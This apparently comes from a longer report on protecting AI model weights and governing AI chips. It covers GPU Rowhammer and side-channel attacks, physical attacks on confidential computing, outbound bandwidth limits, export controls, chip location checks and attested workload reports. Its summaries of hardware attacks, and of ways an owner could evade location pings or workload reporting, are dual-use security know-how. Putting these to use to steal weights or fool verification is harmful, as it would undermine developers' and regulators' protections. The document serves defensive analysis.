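NVIDIA told the team that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The team answered that the attack doesn't need shared NVLink. The tests used containers, the only way to give customers separate partitions on a GH200, so they don't show that the same leak exists in confidential mode. The simplest precaution is to rent whole GPUs.

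Memory errors could give an attacker more control. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flipped bits to alter the tables that determine which GPU memory a program may access. The attacker's program could then read and write memory throughout the GPU, and use that access to take over the CPU.

NVIDIA's main recommended defence was error-correcting memory. But in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) gained elevated privileges on an A6000 with error correction switched on. Such memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. After detecting two, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. The researchers could also crash the GPU about once an hour.

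Both studies attacked GPUs with GDDR6 memory, so their success rates don't carry over to data-centre GPUs with HBM, a different kind of memory. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU, which is difficult if the victim rents the whole device. A vulnerable serving program could still let the attacker in, as happened at NEAR AI. A successful attack could have worse consequences on Vera Rubin, because its design lets an accepted GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly.

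Chips also give off electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers they process. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered weights from a two-layer image network by holding a probe close to a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. In exploratory tests, they also detected signals from a language model on an RTX 4090 graphics card from 100 cm away, through glass. Neither experiment came close to extracting trillions of weights from a rack of 72 water-cooled GPUs.

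### Physical access to a Vera Rubin rack

StorageReview reports that the Vera Rubin rack has "every bus encrypted in transit". That doesn't rule out an attack like TEE.fail, because the memory traffic TEE.fail targeted was encrypted too. Whether the rack resists such an attack depends largely on whether identical data produces identical ciphertext.

An attacker with physical access can also still reach the connection between the processor and its memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that each Vera CPU uses eight removable SOCAMM2 memory modules. A rack has 36 CPUs and therefore 288 modules, each with a connector between the processor and its memory. The TEE.fail equipment wouldn't fit without changes because the modules use LPDDR5X instead of ordinary server memory. The different connector makes an attack harder but doesn't encrypt the data.

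Vera also uses Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, so its attestation software differs from Intel's. If its signing keys never enter the removable memory, a probe on that memory couldn't capture them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of physical attacks on a Vera Rubin rack. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether the memory encryption is deterministic and where the signing keys are stored. Until there is an independent test, it is safer to assume that someone who can open the rack can defeat its protection.

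### Suppliers, employees and users

A supplier can tamper with a server before anyone checks it. For example, an attacker could install a WireTap device through the supply chain (The Hacker News, 2025). Guarding the data centre doesn't help if the server arrives with a probe inside, so a developer also needs to inspect servers on delivery. Confidential computing can't protect against a dishonest or compromised chipmaker either.

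The developer's own staff may have easier ways to take the weights. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, where rack hardware offers no protection. Confidential computing helps against employees only when the developer keeps all readable copies inside protected machines and requires several people to approve new software or the release of a key.

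Employees can also take knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on a training method. A rival with the method and enough computing power may not need the weights.

Users can also copy a model without breaking in, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process called distillation. The copy has different weights and may be less capable, but it can still reproduce much of what made the original valuable. Horvath and colleagues also describe methods that calculate a model's parameters directly from its responses. Encrypting the GPU's connections doesn't prevent any of this, but a provider can limit how many requests each user makes and how much detail the responses contain.

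### RAND's security levels and developers' commitments

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels based on which attackers a developer can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
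| SL4 | Leading state cyber organizations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organizations, with the weights as a top priority |

These levels apply to a developer's entire system, so confidential hardware alone doesn't achieve any of them. A company with perfect GPU protection might still fail at SL2 if it keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop. RAND still recommends confidential computing because it keeps many host programs and administrators from reading the weights. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker may bribe a technician or intercept a delivery, so current Intel and AMD protection needs strong physical security around it.

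*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, criminals may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND assigned to states.

Some developers have made public commitments on weight security. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard alongside Claude Opus 4. The measures included limits on outbound bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, which places it below SL4. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security in line with SL2 for several dangerous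 capabilities and SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

Companies can revise these voluntary commitments, and they have released much stronger models since 2025. A customer or investor should ask which security level a developer now applies to a particular model and who outside the company has checked it.

### Limiting outbound traffic

An outbound limit restricts how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. It works because weights are large and text is small. For 500 GB of weights:

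500 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits

At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes under seven minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 4.6 days, which gives the security team time to notice and cut the connection.

The slower rate can still be enough for a text service, though images and video need far more bandwidth. In the MLPerf test described earlier, 32 Rubin GPUs serving Kimi K3 produced 41,414 tokens per second. At the same rate per GPU, a rack of 72 would produce about 93,000. With four bytes of text per token, that is about 3 megabits per second. Streaming formats can add many bytes to each token, so the service should apply the formatting after the data has passed the point where the rate is limited.

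| Data | Size | Time at 10 Gb/s | Time at 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 14 days |
| The example's weights | 500 GB | 6.7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| A billion tokens of answers | 4 GB | 3 seconds | 53 minutes |
| A small set of fine-tuned weights | 1 GB | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a microsecond | 26 microseconds |

The limit does little to protect the small items at the bottom. Horvath and colleagues note that when a company adapts an open model with LoRA, a thief needs only the small set of added weights. The outputs needed for distillation also fit easily within the limit. The encryption key is the most dangerous case, because a cloud operator may already store the encrypted weight files. So the developer has to isolate the keys as well as slow the network.

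A limit on how fast each rack can send data also becomes weaker as the service grows. If 100 racks hold the same model and each can send 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all of them can take a different part from each and copy 500 GB in 67 minutes. The developer has to monitor the total data leaving the site, including through backups, software updates and links to other data centres. Attackers can also shrink the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the copying time but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

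A limit works only against attackers who don't control the device that enforces it. In the developer's own data centre, a limit can slow a remote intruder or an employee without access to the network equipment. In a rented data centre, it won't stop the operator, who can reconfigure the network or carry out a disk.

### Weaknesses in the underlying cryptography

Confidential computing also depends on algorithms that nobody has broken. Attestation relies on digital signatures, and the CPU and GPU use a key exchange to protect the data they send each other.

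If someone found a mathematical weakness in the signature algorithm, an attacker might be able to forge evidence without touching a server. A weakness in the key exchange might let an operator who has recorded encrypted traffic read it later.

Large quantum computers could break the most widely used signature and key-exchange methods, and the newer US post-quantum standards are designed to resist such attacks. Developers can already ask chipmakers which algorithms their hardware uses for attestation and whether a firmware update can replace them. If the chip's circuits support only one signature algorithm, replacing it may require new hardware.

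## Using interconnect limits and attested hardware in rules and agreements

Governments can use the properties of AI hardware to limit what a rival can train, to make developers protect their weights, or to check where chips are and what they are doing. The US began by limiting what rivals could train, and its initial rule included a limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth.

### The 2022 bandwidth limit

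The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The second was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times bits per number. Lighter restrictions started at 150 GB/s or 8 trillion operations per second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*.

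A bandwidth limit makes some sense because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data, while many other uses need only one or a few. NVIDIA responded to such a limit by slowing the links between chips without reducing the chips' arithmetic speed. Its A800 had 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of the A100's 600, and its H800 had 400 instead of the H100's 900.

The earlier formula for tensor parallelism shows how much this mattered. The table gives exchange time divided by arithmetic time, at peak speeds, for a model with d = 16,384 and two bytes per number sent.

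| GPU and format | NVLink, one way | Split across 8 GPUs | Split across 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 450 GB/s | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| H800, BF16 | 200 GB/s | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| H100, FP8 | 450 GB/s | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| H800, FP8 | 200 GB/s | 1.41 | 0.60 |

With the slower links, the ratio rises above 1, where overlap can no longer hide all the communication, only for the eight-way split in FP8. A developer can avoid that by splitting each layer across four GPUs instead. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s without tensor parallelism and reached about the same speed per GPU as NVIDIA later did on H100s.

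Bandwidth limits may still work, because a fixed limit gets stricter as chips get faster. If a Rubin GPU had only 0.3 TB/s in each direction, the expert exchange in the earlier Kimi K2.7 example would take 19 times as long as the FP8 arithmetic, and software would have much more trouble hiding that delay.

Another weakness of the rule was that it covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that scored below 4,800 could have links of any speed. Four chips, each with a quarter of the H800's arithmetic speed and the same links, would together match its arithmetic speed and have four times its bandwidth. The buyer would pay for more chips, switches and electricity, and would have to divide the model into more pieces. Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix also joins many weaker chips, and a US limit on NVIDIA's links doesn't affect how Huawei connects its own.

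### The switch to arithmetic limits

A year later, BIS dropped the bandwidth condition in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A performance score of at least 4,800, renamed total processing performance (TPP), was now enough to put a chip under control. The H800 scores about 15,800, far above that threshold. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92.

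According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI. An official added that the density test was meant to stop makers from combining small chips to get around the performance limit.

NVIDIA then cut compute instead of interconnect bandwidth. Its H20 had a TPP of about 2,400 but kept the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and had faster memory than the H100. In BF16, it could perform about 330 operations in the time it took to send a byte over NVLink, compared with about 4,900 for the H800. The H20 was poor for training but good for decode, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

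### Export rules in December 2026

The US now allows sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, but not sales of Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The January 2026 rule that allows this applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and less than 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Neither limit covers the bandwidth between chips. The licences carry conditions that the US will find hard to audit once the chips are in China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

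A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

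A Rubin GPU performs 35,000 trillion dense four-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 140,000. The limit is therefore 85 Rubin GPUs (slightly more than one rack) or about 760 H100s.

Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. With a method like DiLoCo, sites can train one model while exchanging updates only once every few hundred steps. The definition has no bandwidth figure, so it isn't obvious whether such sites would be linked.

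Congress may go further. On December 8, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that the House could vote on the same week. The bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

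Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined chips as a chokepoint. The H800 supports this argument for bandwidth limits, since software recovered most of the performance lost to its slower links. The argument is weaker for limits on arithmetic. A better algorithm lets a developer do more with few chips, but it usually helps a rival with many chips too, so a limit on arithmetic can preserve a gap even if it doesn't stop progress.

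### Legal duties to secure weights

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to describe how they protect weights. They leave the choice of method to the developer.

| Measure | What it requires for weights | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and follow it | Not mentioned |
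| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers publish a similar framework | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest models; the code lists specific measures | Listed in the code, where appropriate |
| US export control on some model weights | A licence to send them abroad | Removed in November 2026 |

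A developer that publishes weak security practices and follows them complies with this part of SB 53. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft that causes neither.

The EU code is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and restrict physical access to data centres. The code also calls for attested trusted execution environments to protect weights in use "where appropriate", which leaves room for judgement. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same goal.

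The US federal government came closest to regulating weights directly in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created an export category for the weights of the largest closed models. Commerce announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, as Morrison Foerster reports. Even if enforced, the Diffusion Rule would have controlled where developers sent weights more than how they stored them.

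Attested hardware could make these duties easier to check. Each time a key server releases a model's decryption key, it can save the attestation evidence from the machine that requested it. A regulator could then confirm that every recorded release went to genuine hardware running approved software. These records wouldn't reveal a copy of the model made before encryption, or one on a researcher's laptop.

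Requiring confidential computing by law is harder to justify today. If NVIDIA's processor table is right, a developer with GB300 racks couldn't comply without giving up the 72-GPU domain. Vera Rubin is supposed to solve this problem, but nobody has published an independent security test of it. A rule could instead name the attackers that the protection must stop, such as a host administrator or a thief with physical access, and require outside testing. Developers could then use confidential computing where it works and guards, access controls or outbound limits elsewhere.

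### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the speed of light. A landmark server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance. A chip that answers in 5 ms is within 500 km of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, an answer would take at least 25 ms. (Radio signals through air are faster, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond.)

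The response time gives only a maximum distance, because slow signing, a busy network or an indirect cable route can make a nearby chip look far away. A late response is therefore a reason to investigate. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond.

Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, often through a shell company in a third country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that pings can't help much at that stage because the chips are in boxes. The first sign of diversion may be that a chip never reports from its destination. To notice this, someone has to know where each chip should be, even after it changes hands.

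CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for this and having a certified third party run the servers. CSET prefers pings backed by physical inspections. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but Avellar warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the video.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the total cost below $1 million for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The top of that range is less than a third of the estimated price of one Kyber rack.

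Some designs reveal less about the owner. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check that neighbouring systems are still present, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. For rack-scale hardware, the checks should include other racks, because a thief who takes one rack moves all 72 of its GPUs together.

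### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of export, but it isn't law yet. The version introduced in the Senate in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification (US Congress). The text Huizenga (2026) offered in June 2026 as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* gave it one year and was more flexible, letting Commerce accept on-site audits, pings, or regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. The December defence bill includes new chip-tracking requirements, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, but its wording may differ from the June text.

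The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But NVIDIA's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). This is Foster's account, and NVIDIA put nothing in writing. The account is believable, though, because NVIDIA already sells software that monitors chips across data centres and can indicate which country they are in.

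Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that its "periodic" inspections could give owners time to move chips before a visit. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem by making visits random. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes.

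The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the same chips run in US government and military systems, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal their locations or let an attacker disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but this overstates the June text. Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes for location checks, but a maker could still add one. A better answer to the concern about remote shut-off is that a signed reply to a ping doesn't need any of these functions. The privacy risk remains, though limiting who receives the timing data would reduce it.

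In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services to location tracking. These measures are worth having whether or not location tracking works, because a location check can't detect a banned customer using a legally installed chip over the internet.

### Hardware that limits what a cluster can do

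Some researchers want chips themselves to enforce rules. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) examines two designs. In one, a chip can communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so a buyer can't combine small systems into a large one. In the other, a chip stops working unless its licence is regularly renewed.

The fixed set is a more flexible version of the 2022 bandwidth limit. Suppose every rack keeps its full NVLink speed, but firmware limits the data leaving it. If two racks are training copies of DeepSeek-V3, each has to send the other 1.34 TB of gradients.

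| Limit on outgoing data per rack | Time to send the gradients | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None (14.4 TB/s) | 0.09 seconds | The racks can exchange gradients at every step |
| 1 GB/s | 22 minutes | The racks can exchange updates every few hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 12 days | Joint training is impractical without extreme compression |

A 1 GB/s limit wouldn't prevent training across racks with a method like DiLoCo, because the racks would exchange updates only once every 500 steps, or every 2.8 hours at 20 seconds per step. At 10 megabits per second, a rack could still serve text, which needs about 3 megabits per second for a model like Kimi K3. But it couldn't send KV caches to another rack, and it would need a separate route for loading new weights, which would also have to be guarded. If its weights were updated frequently, the rack could also generate answers for someone else's reinforcement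 learning, since the answers are very small.

Such limits would therefore work best for customers who only want to serve finished models. They also make the hardware less useful to honest buyers, who may need to change what a rack does.

### Showing a workload to an inspector

An agreement between countries might require developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. To check compliance, an inspector would need to learn something about the workload, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. That protection is useful because an inspector with access to the weights could steal them.

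A signed summary could serve both purposes. It would use the same attestation as key release, with an extra program inside the protected area:

1. The developer and the inspector agree on a small measuring program. Both can read its source and build it themselves.
2. The program runs beside the training software in the trusted execution environment. It counts the tokens processed and calculates the operations from the size of the model.
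3. At the end of each day, it writes a summary with the number of operations, the number of chips, and hashes of the weights at the start and end of the day. The weights, data and code stay inside.
4. The hardware signs the summary along with the measuring program's hash and a fresh number from the inspector.
5. The inspector checks the signature and adds up the operations for each run.

The inspector needs the weight hashes because one rack's daily total looks harmless by itself. At a quarter of peak FP8 speed, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs performs about 2.7 × 10²² operations a day, so 100 racks would take 37 days to reach the threshold. If one day's final hash matches the next day's starting hash, the inspector knows both days' work belongs to the same run. An owner could break this chain by changing a single weight overnight, so the program should require a declaration for any starting weights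 that are neither newly initialized nor in an earlier summary.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a related check. Chips occasionally record a hash of the weights they are training, and the developer keeps enough records for someone to repeat part of the run later. If the repeat is done in a protected machine that both sides trust, the inspector learns only whether the results match.

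The summary covers only chips that take part, so the inspector also needs a reliable count of all the chips a country has. The inspector can't tell from operation counts what a model is for. NVIDIA's protected mode disables the GPU's performance counters, so the program has to count the work in software, and a flaw in that software might let some work go unrecorded.

### Objections to attested reports

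The biggest problem is that the suspect owns the hardware and can tamper with it in private for years, whereas confidential computing usually protects a developer from an operator. TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment is enough to forge attestation evidence from current Intel servers. A smuggler with a GPU's signing key could also place an ordinary computer near the landmark server and have it respond in place of a chip in another country.

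Avellar replies that a check can be useful without being impossible to evade, as long as evasion costs more. This argument works well for export controls, where smugglers want to make a profit. It is weaker for an agreement between major powers, because a government may spend whatever it takes to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), which Avellar cites, therefore combines security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. It also notes that most of the technology hasn't been built or thoroughly tested.

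Another obstacle is that the chipmaker controls the keys. NVIDIA could use them to approve a false report, or a government could force it to. China is unlikely to accept evidence that depends entirely on an American company, and the US is just as unlikely to rely on Huawei's signature. Requiring signatures from two makers in different countries would help, as would monitoring devices that both sides build and inspect together. Neither measure would help if both sides' hardware had flaws that only one side knew about.

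Owners also worry about surveillance and remote shut-off. NVIDIA opposes backdoors and kill switches in its chips, and Chinese authorities have questioned whether its chips already have them. Transformer reports concern that tracking could drive foreign customers to Huawei. For location checks and signed summaries, designers can keep the reporting function separate from anything that controls the chip, so that a stolen inspector's key exposes reports but can't stop a data centre. This separation isn't possible with renewable licences, because the chip is supposed to stop when the licence runs out. Whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI services by withholding them, and so can anyone who steals the chip's record of which licences to accept and manages to change it.
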